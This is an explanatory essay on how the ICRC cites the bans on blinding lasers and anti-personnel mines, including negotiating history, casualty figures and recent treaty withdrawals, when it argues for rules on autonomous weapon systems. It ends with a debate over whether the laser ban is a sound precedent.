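# How the International Committee of the Red Cross uses the bans on blinding lasers and landmines to argue for rules on autonomous weapons

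## The ban on blinding laser weapons, 1986 to 1998

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that assists victims of war and promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armies may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. In the 1990s it helped bring about two bans, one in 1995 on laser weapons designed to blind and one in 1997 on anti-personnel mines. It now cites both when it asks states for a treaty on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which it defines as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation. What the two bans show about such a treaty is disputed, and depends a good deal on how each ban came about.

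The ICRC concerns itself with weapons because states have charged it, through the statutes of the Red Cross movement, with working for the faithful application of IHL and preparing the law's development. It has no vote in treaty negotiations, so it convenes experts, publishes their findings, proposes wording and lobbies governments. In *Blinding Laser Weapons*, Peters (1996), who attended the laser negotiations for the campaign group Human Rights Watch, likened the ICRC's early work on lasers to preventive medicine.

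IHL applies two general tests to any weapon. The first, which mainly protects civilians, forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that users cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The second protects soldiers by forbidding weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm beyond what military necessity justifies. This second test goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed small exploding bullets, and governments restated it in 1977 in Article 35 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Both tests are abstract, and governments often disagree about whether a particular weapon fails them.

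A treaty on the particular weapon can settle the disagreement. States usually make such treaties as protocols to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), each covering one kind of weapon. The first three protocols covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. In practice, states adopt new protocols by consensus, so a single state can block one if it keeps objecting.

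Lasers did not fit this system well. A laser rifle can be aimed at one person, so the case against it had to rest on unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck, the deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, wrote the fullest account of the campaign, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). She recalled that officials readily agreed that civilians needed protection, but many found it hard to accept that the law limited what one could do to an enemy soldier in battle.

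### From a failed resolution to a draft treaty

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland brought a draft resolution to the 25th International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments and Red Cross societies meet. The draft noted that existing law might already forbid using lasers to blind people. A few states with an interest in such weapons objected, and most others thought the subject was science fiction. The conference settled for an appeal to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

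In September 1988 the US Army's chief lawyer, the Judge Advocate General, issued a legal opinion concluding that American soldiers could lawfully use lasers to blind enemy soldiers. The ICRC's casebook reproduces it as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). The Judge Advocate General based this conclusion partly on the repeated rejection of proposals for a ban, reasoning that nobody would need a new rule if blinding by laser were already illegal. The opinion also described lasers as more humane than bullets and shell fragments, which blind people too and often kill them. It added that any ban would create an inconsistency, because a rangefinder aimed at a tank could lawfully blind the men riding on it, while turning a laser on a soldier walking ten metres away would be illegal.

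The ICRC meanwhile set about collecting evidence. It held four expert meetings:

- In June 1989 weapons specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether anyone was likely to make such lasers in quantity, whether they would blind in most cases, and whether the law already covered them.
- In May and June 1990 a smaller group studied the physics and the medicine. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina and concentrates it some 100,000 times, so a beam too weak to hurt other tissue can destroy central vision for good.
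- In November 1990 surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban maintained that it was no worse.
- In April 1991, 37 government officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, considered the law with some of the scientists.

The officials disagreed about whether blinding by laser was already illegal, but the great majority favoured a specific rule and thought a CCW protocol was the sensible form for it. From then on, the ICRC could seek a ban without settling the legal argument, which it could not win, because a state could support a new ban without conceding that existing law already prohibited blinding by laser.

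The chance for a ban came in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on mines, and the agenda left room for a new protocol only because Sweden kept pressing for it. States prepared for the conference in a Group of Governmental Experts, which gave lasers one session at its third meeting, in August 1994. Sweden proposed banning the use of laser beams against people when serious damage to their sight was intended or expected. The ICRC's text began, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." Several governments objected because this covered blinding by any device, and they would accept only a ban on blinding with lasers.

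Twenty-five countries supported a protocol by the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995. France and Britain had worries about the drafting, but only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the trouble a protocol would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits" (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*).

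By then the ICRC had begun to campaign publicly. Its book of expert findings was too dense for this purpose, so in September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. National Red Cross societies lobbied their own politicians. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and the American Blinded Veterans Association joined the call for a ban. The European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union also called for one, in resolutions that dealt mainly with the far better-known issue of mines.

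### Why the United States changed its position

Two products helped to end talk of blinding lasers as science fiction. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco showed a tripod-mounted "laser disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the main uses. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) set out its specifications, which gave a range of two to three kilometres against the naked eye. The American counterpart was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), mounted on an M16 rifle. The US Army described it as a weapon against optical equipment but also stated that it could burn out a retina at 3,000 feet.

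In May 1995, Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programmes. Human Rights Watch (1995) was the first to identify them all publicly, and warned that the Army hoped to get approval the following month to produce the LCMS. Doswald-Beck writes that the report, the press coverage and further approaches by the ICRC prompted a high-level Pentagon review. In 2015, Human Rights Watch used the history of the laser ban to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons.

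Members of Congress also pressed the administration. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had written to President Clinton and his secretaries of state and defense the previous winter. Clinton replied in February that negotiations on lasers might draw attention away from mines. Peters found this unconvincing because the three legislators were also leading supporters of a mine ban. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress signed a new letter to the secretary of defense, William Perry.

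On 1 September 1995, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations on a ban. He had found few senior officers willing to defend blinding as useful or proper. His deputy undersecretary for policy, Jan Lodal, said, "Whether legal or not, it seemed something that many people were uncomfortable with." Lodal added that there was no ascertainable military requirement for it.

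Doswald-Beck, Peters and Human Rights Watch all took part in the campaign, so their accounts naturally emphasize its influence. The timing supports them, since the review followed the report and the letters. But Lodal's remark points to a condition that the campaigners did not create, which is that few Pentagon commanders wanted the weapons they were being pressed to give up. The United States had spent, by some estimates, more than $400 million on tactical lasers without fully fielding one. In his 1997 message asking the Senate to approve the protocol, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), Clinton wrote that blinding lasers were "not needed by our military forces".

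It still cost the Army a programme. On 31 August, the day before Perry's announcement, the Army had signed a production contract for the LCMS, and it meant to go ahead on the ground that the weapon was not specifically designed to blind. Perry's deputy, John White, ordered it to stop on 5 October, while the diplomats in Vienna were finishing the text. The Army obeyed, and its vice chief of staff wrote back that the programme was fully consistent with policy and the law of war, according to an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995). The Pentagon disclosed the cancellation on 12 October 1995. (Doswald-Beck's article puts the briefing in 1996, which is a misprint: her own footnote has 1995, and the Associated Press story ran on 13 October of that year.)

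### What the protocol says

The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995, after a committee had negotiated it in four half-day sessions. A few of the most interested states settled the hardest wording among themselves on 3 October and presented it to the rest as the only possible version. The *Commentary on Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1998) notes that Doswald-Beck's account of the talks differs in part from that of W. Hays Parks, the Army lawyer who had drafted the 1988 opinion.

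Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The phrase came from Perry's policy. The delegations disagreed about the word "specifically". The French took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose, such as disabling gunsights. The Americans said it covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. The ICRC's delegate urged the delegations to put the American meaning into the text, and they did so after consulting their capitals. The ban therefore applies to weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". This wording was the ICRC's clearest success in the drafting, and without it a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by advertising a second use.

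The same article forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone. Austria had pushed for this, arguing that a state bound by the protocol might otherwise supply them to a state that was not. Goldblat wrote in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* that this was the first time IHL had banned both the use and the transfer of a specific weapon. Production stayed legal because, although ten states wanted to prohibit it, four objected that a ban would need verification, which they said there was no time to negotiate.

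Article 2 is what remains of a proposed ban on blinding as such. The January draft had prohibited using laser beams against eyesight as a method of warfare, whatever the laser's original purpose. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face a war crimes charge. Germany answered that governments should worry more about the victims, and proposed outlawing orders to blind. China found this too weak because it didn't cover soldiers who blinded people on their own initiative. The final text drops the prohibition and instead requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid causing permanent blindness with any laser system.

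**Article 3** exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". The first part keeps rangefinders and target designators legal. The words about optical equipment were added late on 3 October and are the most contested in the protocol. If a laser burns out a battlefield camera and the beam also catches a bystander's eye, the injury is clearly incidental. Binoculars are different because the laser leaves the glass undamaged, and the glass gathers the light and directs it into the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argued that such blindness is direct and deliberate, so the exemption cannot cover it. Arkin, like the campaigners in Vienna, read the text as banning only attacks on the naked eye.

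Her reading makes better sense of the word "incidental", but Article 1 supports the critics, since it mentions only unenhanced vision. In practice the gap is narrower than it looks, because a laser that blinds through binoculars at several kilometres will generally blind the naked eye at several hundred metres. But the ban depends on what a weapon was designed to do, and a maker can always say that it designed the laser for use against people looking through binoculars at the longer range.

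Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to acuity below 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision must be 20 feet away to see what a normal eye sees at 200. Professor Marshall, an expert the ICRC flew in, explained that such figures measure blur, as in cataracts, and are poorly suited to laser injuries, which destroy patches of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number, and one said its weapons designers needed it.

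The protocol has no compliance clause. Austria, with strong support from India, had proposed only a duty to consult over problems, but the committee ran out of time. The protocol also does not say that it applies in civil wars. The delegates had agreed that it should, and had planned to copy the wording from the revised mines protocol, but the mine talks collapsed at the same conference.

No body existed to interpret the protocol, so its meaning depended on how each state read it, and an early reading was narrow. On 1 November 1995 Parks wrote, in a preliminary analysis signed for the Judge Advocate General, that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier. On this view, the protocol was aimed at mass blinding. Leahy and Evans protested, and in May 1996 Perry rejected the interpretation in writing, adding that the Pentagon had no intention of paying for weapons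 it could not use. The Pentagon had also cancelled the LCMS, even though its makers had described it in terms close to the Article 3 exemption. Doswald-Beck took this as a sign that states would follow the protocol's purpose over its loopholes. The cancellation is good evidence about Perry's Pentagon but weaker evidence about the protocol, because the order came before the conference had adopted it.

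### "Isn't it better to blind than to kill?"

American delegates in Vienna repeatedly asked why the law should forbid a soldier to blind an enemy he may lawfully shoot dead. The ICRC had expected the question. Its paper for sceptics, *Blinding laser weapons*, answered that most war wounds do not kill and that 60 per cent of casualties recover fully, whereas nobody recovers from a laser burn to the central retina. It also argued that lasers would not replace bullets, because an attacker cannot tell from a distance whether the beam has worked and so will fire his other weapons too, at someone who can no longer take cover. As many people would die, and many more would be blinded. The paper added that blindness leaves a person "virtually unable to work or to function independently".

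Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* later criticized that last claim as a jaundiced view of disabled people, millions of whom lead productive and happy lives, and described the ICRC's remarks on treatment as out of date. The article also objected more broadly that a ban on one technology may oblige soldiers to kill where a less lethal weapon would have been enough.

The criticism is fair about the description of blind people's lives, but it doesn't address the point about combined use. The wider objection assumes that an army would fire the laser instead of the rifle, which the ICRC denied. No army has used such lasers widely enough to show how they affect the number of deaths, so neither side can prove its case from experience. States agreed to ban the weapon in 1995 while still disagreeing about whether it caused unnecessary suffering in the legal sense, and Peters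 concluded that the ban may rest largely on a simple belief that deliberate blinding is horrific.

### Was the weapon banned before anyone used it?

Protocol IV came into force on 30 July 1998, by which time 27 states had ratified it. The ICRC said in a press release, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), that this was the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before it was deployed on the battlefield. Much of the protocol's appeal as a precedent comes from that claim, which needs qualifying.

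The ICRC's own earlier statements are hard to reconcile with it. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that during the Vienna conference the ICRC described an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War as one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. The soldier had been measuring the distance to an Iraqi bunker through a monocular rangefinder when he saw a red flash and lost the sight in his left eye. Human Rights Watch is more cautious, citing military doctors who found injuries consistent with laser burns and linked the danger to rangefinders and aiming devices in general, so the flash may have come from an ordinary Iraqi rangefinder. Another American was hurt during exercises among friendly forces. The United States had sent two types of laser weapon to the Gulf, Stingray and Dazer, but used neither.

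Doswald-Beck writes that states banned the weapon before its use in battle, but mentions an older case in a footnote. Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships in the early 1980s, which Doswald-Beck calls the only blinding laser ever deployed. It reportedly disturbed the vision of attacking pilots for a time in the Falklands War. There is stronger evidence from the Iran-Iraq war of 1980 to 1988. US military intelligence thought laser eye injuries were highly probable, and a CIA document of June 1997 put the number of documented Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers at more than 4,000. The agency thought this was enough to show that Iraq had used some lasers specifically to injure. Many of the lasers may have been tank rangefinders aimed at people.

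Armies had probably used lasers against eyes before 1995, but they had not issued purpose-built blinding weapons in significant numbers. Peters's wording, that the ban came before "widescale deployment", is therefore safer.

Allegations have continued since. An American sergeant in Bosnia suffered minor eye injuries from a laser in 1998, and the Pentagon could not establish its source, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998). In August 2016 a Ukrainian official accused Russian forces of testing laser weapons on three border guards, who had retinal burns, and by October 2018 Ukraine's border service had counted seven such attacks since 2014. At least five of the injured recovered almost all their sight. None of these incidents is a documented use of a weapon that Article 1 prohibits. The Ukrainian reports did not identify the devices, and some of the victims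 had been looking through binoculars, which raises the dispute over the wording of Article 3 again. Proving a breach would require finding out what the laser was designed for, and the protocol gives nobody the power to inspect it.

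## The ban on anti-personnel mines, 1980 to 2026

The ICRC had to predict the harm blinding lasers would do, but it could count the people anti-personnel mines had already hurt. These mines explode when someone steps on them or catches a tripwire. The ICRC now calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons because nobody chooses the victim. By the late 1980s armies and rebels had been laying mines for decades, and ICRC surgeons were treating a growing number of civilians injured by them.

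### Evidence from the hospitals

In 1989 and 1990 the ICRC studied mine injuries at its hospitals on the Thai-Cambodian and Afghan-Pakistani borders, using epidemiological methods to measure the danger to civilians and the burden on the hospitals. Mine victims needed far more operations, more blood and longer stays than people hurt by most other weapons. In *Intervention by ICRC*, a 2011 speech to the mine treaty's members, Stroun called the study a turning point. It made the ICRC doubt whether anyone could use mines without breaking the rules on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering.

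Stroun gave no patient numbers, but *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines* (Coupland and Russbach, 1994) describes 3,264 mine patients from the wars in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan. The figures come from a database of war wounds that the ICRC opened in July 1990. Surgeons amputated one leg in 1,284 cases (39 per cent) and both legs in another 110. About 4 per cent of the patients died in hospital. Roughly a third of all the patients were women, girls, boys under 16 or men over 50, whom Coupland and Russbach counted as non-combatants.

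That method leaves out every civilian man of fighting age, so the real civilian share was probably higher. The death rate is also a poor guide to how deadly mines are, because it covers only people who lived long enough to reach a surgeon. Coupland and Russbach thought fewer than one in ten Afghan victims reached an ICRC hospital. They also observed that admissions rose sharply after the government in Kabul fell in April 1992, as refugees went home across mined land.

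In April 1993 the ICRC's medical division brought 60 officers, diplomats, doctors, lawyers and clearance experts to Montreux. It also invited mine manufacturers, but they did not reply. The participants concluded that fighters often laid mines to terrorise civilians or wreck an economy, but admitted that objective data were scarce. They estimated that 100 to 200 million live mines lay in at least 27 countries, and that removing one cost 100 times as much as buying and laying it. At about that time, the US State Department estimated that there were 84 million, in 64 countries. Several participants wanted to prohibit all mines at once, while others preferred to start with mines that detectors cannot find or that lack a self-destruct mechanism.

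### From restriction to a call for prohibition

The existing law on mines was the CCW's original Protocol II, from 1980. Coupland and Russbach pointed out that it restricted the use of mines but not their production or export, and that it essentially applied only to wars between states.

In January 1994 the ICRC asked a group of military experts what military purpose mines served. The experts defended the mine as a legitimate weapon with no viable substitute and blamed the humanitarian disaster on irregular forces. The ICRC still decided in February to support a total ban, and its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called for one that year. When the ICRC had consulted officials about lasers, by contrast, most of them had favoured a new rule.

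The Vienna conference that adopted the laser protocol in October 1995 reached no agreement on mines. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, wrote in the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996) that governments in the negotiations usually argued either that the mines they preferred already complied with the mines protocol or that the protocol should be changed to allow them.

Sommaruga blamed the deadlock on the military powers, "North and South". On 22 November 1995 the ICRC began an international advertising campaign to stigmatise anti-personnel mines. According to the organisation's report of the launch, ICRC (1995), Sommaruga said the solution would now have to rest on "the dictates of the public conscience".

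The CCW talks ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with Amended Protocol II. It extended the rules to civil wars and outlawed anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, but it let armies keep using other anti-personnel mines under conditions. The ICRC also disliked the definition, which covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near or touches them. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) explains that the ICRC feared a manufacturer would claim some other primary purpose. The ICRC had closed a similar loophole in the laser protocol in Vienna, but it failed to close this one.

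### Did armies need mines?

Defence ministries resisted a ban because they considered mines indispensable, and the ICRC could find no public study of whether they were right. It tried to fill the gap with Blagden's report, usually known by its subtitle, *Friend or Foe?* Blagden had spent his career in combat engineering and weapons research before advising the UN on mine clearance. He examined 26 conflicts since 1940, using only open sources. In February 1996, he and seven other officers, each from a different country, met in Geneva and unanimously agreed on the conclusions.

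Blagden found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines to defend Kuwait in the Gulf War, yet the American 1st Infantry Division broke through in two hours instead of the expected 18. In Korea and in the Iran-Iraq war, infantry crossed minefields on foot and accepted the casualties. Minefields also fail to stop anyone unless troops watch them constantly and cover them with fire. Armies had seldom marked and mapped their mines as their own doctrine required. The wars between India and Pakistan were an exception. They were short, and both armies were disciplined and cleared the ground almost immediately afterwards.

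The officers concluded that the humanitarian consequences of these mines far outweighed their "limited military utility", and called for a ban. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed this position. The list is less representative than it sounds, since 19 of the 55 came from Peru and Slovenia and none came from the United States, Russia or China. However, Blagden quoted Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps, in support.

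Others disagreed, and the ICRC printed some of their objections:

- A US Army briefing paper of August 1995 maintained that anti-personnel mines save American soldiers' lives. It cited both world wars, Korea and the Gulf, though not Vietnam.
- Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, disputed Blagden's account of Australian minefields in Vietnam. He wrote that the army had fenced and recorded them scrupulously and cleared them before leaving.
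- Military and strategic analysts from 14 Asian countries, meeting in Manila in July 1997, adopted most of the conclusions but softened some. The Geneva officers had written that border minefields "have not proved successful" against infiltration. In the Manila text they "have not always" done so.

A deeper problem is that Blagden judged mines by whether they decided wars. Hardly any single weapon does, so a mine could fail that test and still be worth having. He granted that mines had marginal tactical value in certain demanding conditions, and a small country facing a larger army may want even a marginal delay. The ICRC had also called for a ban two years before publishing the study, so it was not a disinterested sponsor. His evidence on how armies use mines is more persuasive. If professional armies rarely mark, map and clear their minefields, rules that depend on their doing so will not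 protect many civilians.

### A treaty without the reluctant states

When the CCW talks ended in May 1996, more than 40 states already favoured a total ban. Canada announced that it would host a meeting to plan one. Fifty states took part in Ottawa that October, and 24 more sent observers. At the end of the meeting, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Austria drafted the text, governments negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. The Mine Ban Convention came into force on 1 March 1999.

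Members of the Mine Ban Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and they may not attach reservations. The convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine drops the word "primarily", but it exempts anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that set them off when someone tampers with them.

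Negotiating outside the CCW, which works by consensus, made the total ban possible. A government that wanted to keep its mines could refuse to sign, but it could no longer block the text, so the others did not have to give up the total ban to win its agreement.

The drawback was that several of the most important military powers never joined. President Clinton had championed a ban early on, but the United States stayed out, arguing that it still needed mines in Korea. Russia and China stayed out too. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counted 31 states outside the treaty.

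The treaty still seems to have influenced some countries that never joined it. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States made no new anti-personnel mines after the 1990s and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also paid more than any other country for mine clearance. But this restraint was a matter of policy, so a president could end it without leaving a treaty. The Biden administration sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. On 2 December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits on American use of the mines.

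### Casualties and recent use

Before the treaty, the ICRC estimated that mines killed or wounded about 24,000 people a year. In June 2025 it reported that casualties had fallen by more than 75 per cent since their late-1990s peak, and it credited the treaty with the decline (ICRC 2025). Member states have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 of them have cleared every minefield they knew of. The decline is real but hard to measure exactly, because the early figure was an estimate and the modern counts include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs. Some of the decline must be due to the end of particular wars.

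Casualties have been rising recently. Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition recorded at least 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. That was 10 per cent more than in 2024, according to the clearance charity MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty.

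Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) linked the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That explanation fits Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines widely, better than it fits Syria. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half, largely because people were returning to land that was already mined, a co-author of the survey told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

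The survey found new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in a dozen other countries. Ukraine was the only treaty member among the five governments. The survey also found signs of new mines on the Thai-Cambodian border, where the ICRC had gathered part of its first evidence.

### The withdrawals since 2025

No state had left the treaty before 2025. In March that year, ministers from the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five countries then gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) lists the dates of notice.

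| State | Notice or announcement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | Left on 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | Left on 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | 21 July 2025 | Claims to have suspended the treaty, but remains a member |

All five cited the threat from Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Finland and Poland would produce millions of them. The treaty now has 162 members, including its new member Lebanon, down from 166 before the exits.

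Ukraine cannot leave, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is fighting a war. Its government argues that it may suspend certain obligations during an international armed conflict, as UN News (2025) reported. The other members rejected this in December 2025, stating that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They could not make Ukraine comply, and the final report of their meeting only called on it "to further engage".

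Ukraine's foreign ministry also says that Russia has gained "an asymmetric advantage" from its mass use of anti-personnel mines. That contradicts Blagden's finding that mines have usually had little or no effect on the outcome of a war. The ministry has an obvious interest in making this claim, but Ukraine's army has had to attack through Russian minefields on a scale that few other armies have faced since 1945.

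The exits show how much the ban depends on governments believing that they can manage without mines, though they don't prove that mines would hold back a Russian attack. For a quarter of a century, most members had little reason to question that belief. When five of Russia's neighbours came to expect that they might have to fight it, they left lawfully within a year. The rule against leaving in wartime didn't stop them, because a government that fears war can leave before it starts. No member outside that region has followed them, so the ban has held where governments feel no comparable threat.

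The ICRC opposed the withdrawals before the first state had given notice. On 16 June 2025 its president warned of "a dangerous shift" and rejected the argument that modern mines are safe because they switch themselves off. The ICRC noted that such mines existed before 1997 and that the treaty deliberately covers them. They are lethal while active, they often fail to self-destruct, and somebody still has to clear them. On 30 November 2026 its vice-president went further, in a statement whose heading called on everyone to condemn any use of anti-personnel mines "by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances" (ICRC (2026)). The June statement addressed the harm to civilians but not whether mines would help to defend a border, which was the departing governments' reason for wanting them.

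## The dispute over the laser ban as a model, 2013 to 2020

Campaigners called for a total ban on autonomous weapons years before the ICRC proposed a treaty on them. The campaign group Article 36 did so in March 2012, in a statement that the ICRC reprints in its casebook. Citing mines, the group argued that weapons triggered by a victim's presence can rarely distinguish soldiers from civilians. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic also called for a ban later that year, and a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in April 2013. The ICRC sent an observer to the coalition's first conference but was still considering its own position, according to the coalition's *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*.

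In June 2014 the ICRC (2014) stressed that it was "not at this time joining calls for a moratorium or ban". It repeated this to CCW states in April 2015, in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), and asked them only to consider the legal and ethical questions before going further. That October, the ICRC's *Weapons* (2015), a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, encouraged states to start "fixing limits on autonomy" in how weapons select and attack targets. The ICRC now dates its call for international limits from that year, which is fair, though it had not yet said what the limits should be or whether they needed a treaty. The ICRC (2016) preferred to work out these limits by asking how much human control the law and ethics require.

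The campaign wanted to ban "fully autonomous" weapons, while the ICRC's definition was broader and included some missile defences already in service. In March 2019 the ICRC (2019) responded to the proposed ban. It agreed that weapons beyond any human control would almost certainly be unlawful, but noted that many states had already said they did not intend to build them. It wanted a standard that also covered the weapons armies were developing. It added that public conscience might require banning some types, such as those designed to target people.

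The ICRC made little use of its own history with the two bans in these years. Its main statements to the CCW meetings from 2014 to 2017 mention neither the laser ban nor the mine ban. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an ICRC report on a meeting of experts, cites both as examples of public conscience leading states to make new law. It also compares autonomous weapons with mines, borrowing the phrase "rudimentary autonomous weapons" from a Pentagon legal manual. But it doesn't offer either ban as a model, and it points out that earlier bans were about what a weapon does to people, whereas the objection to autonomous weapons is also about how the decision to use force is made.

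### Human Rights Watch's five parallels

In late 2015 Human Rights Watch argued, as the ICRC had not, that the laser ban was a precedent for banning fully autonomous weapons. *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates written with the Harvard clinic, asked them to open negotiations in December 2016 and conclude a protocol banning these weapons within one or two years. Much of its evidence came from the reports of the ICRC's four expert meetings on lasers. It identified five concerns that had helped produce the laser ban and that also applied to fully autonomous weapons.

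One was the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and now also appears in Additional Protocol I. Under the clause, civilians and soldiers remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. Some lawyers think a weapon can be illegal simply because it offends these principles, while others treat them as a guide to interpreting the remaining rules. Either way, a government can cite the clause as a reason to make new law. Doswald-Beck had done so at the ICRC's 1991 meeting, and the European Parliament used the clause's language to condemn deliberate blinding. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons offend the same principles because a machine has no compassion to restrain it from killing.

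The evidence on danger to civilians is weaker. The case against lasers had rested mainly on what they would do to soldiers, although the ICRC did warn in Vienna that they could blind "large numbers of soldiers or civilians", and Switzerland declared that nobody had ever lost a war by remaining human. The Vienna conference was also negotiating about mines, and some of the statements that Human Rights Watch collected were not about lasers alone. Human Rights Watch concedes in a footnote that Mexico was speaking of both weapons. Denmark's wish for "new and stricter provisions" to protect civilians fits the mine talks at least as well as the laser talks.

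The parallel is closer on proliferation. Experts at the ICRC's meetings called the spread of blinding lasers "inevitable" if development went ahead, and the ICRC told the conference that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at the 1991 meeting estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch compared this with an open letter of July 2015, in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It believed that the argument about proliferation had persuaded armed forces they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers. The argument may have helped, but the Pentagon officials who changed American policy said they had no need for the weapon in the first place.

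The fourth concern was legal clarity. India supported the laser protocol because it thought deliberate blinding was already illegal, while Argentina supported it because it saw a gap in the law. Sweden shared India's view of the law but wanted an explicit rule to settle others' doubts. This is probably the most useful of the five parallels, because states disagree in much the same way about whether existing law is enough for autonomous weapons.

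Finally, Human Rights Watch tried to reassure governments that a ban would not harm legitimate technology. Japan and the United States had worried that a laser ban would affect guidance and range-finding, and Sweden had promised that nobody meant to ban these uses. Twenty years later, armies still used lasers to guide weapons, and surgeons used them to correct eyesight. Human Rights Watch argued that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would likewise spare self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones. But a blinding laser is built for one purpose, whereas a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical from outside.

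### Crootof's twelve conditions

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied on 24 November with *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015). It combined her study of past weapons bans with a similar one by the legal scholar Sean Watts. She had found eight characteristics of successful bans, and he had found seven factors that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate. Because some of these overlapped, the combined list had twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. The table shows how she judged the two weapons.

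| Condition favouring a ban | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Useful, but not uniquely so | No: uniquely effective in some situations |
| Other means can do the job | Yes: lasers that dazzle temporarily | No, where people would die or react too slowly |
| It is familiar and well understood | Yes | No |
| States have regulated it or something similar | Not discussed | No |
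| It is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | Yes: its effects are limited | No |
| Armed forces have not yet adopted it | Yes: not used in combat | No: already in use |
| It causes superfluous injury | Probably | Not necessarily |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | Not discussed | No |
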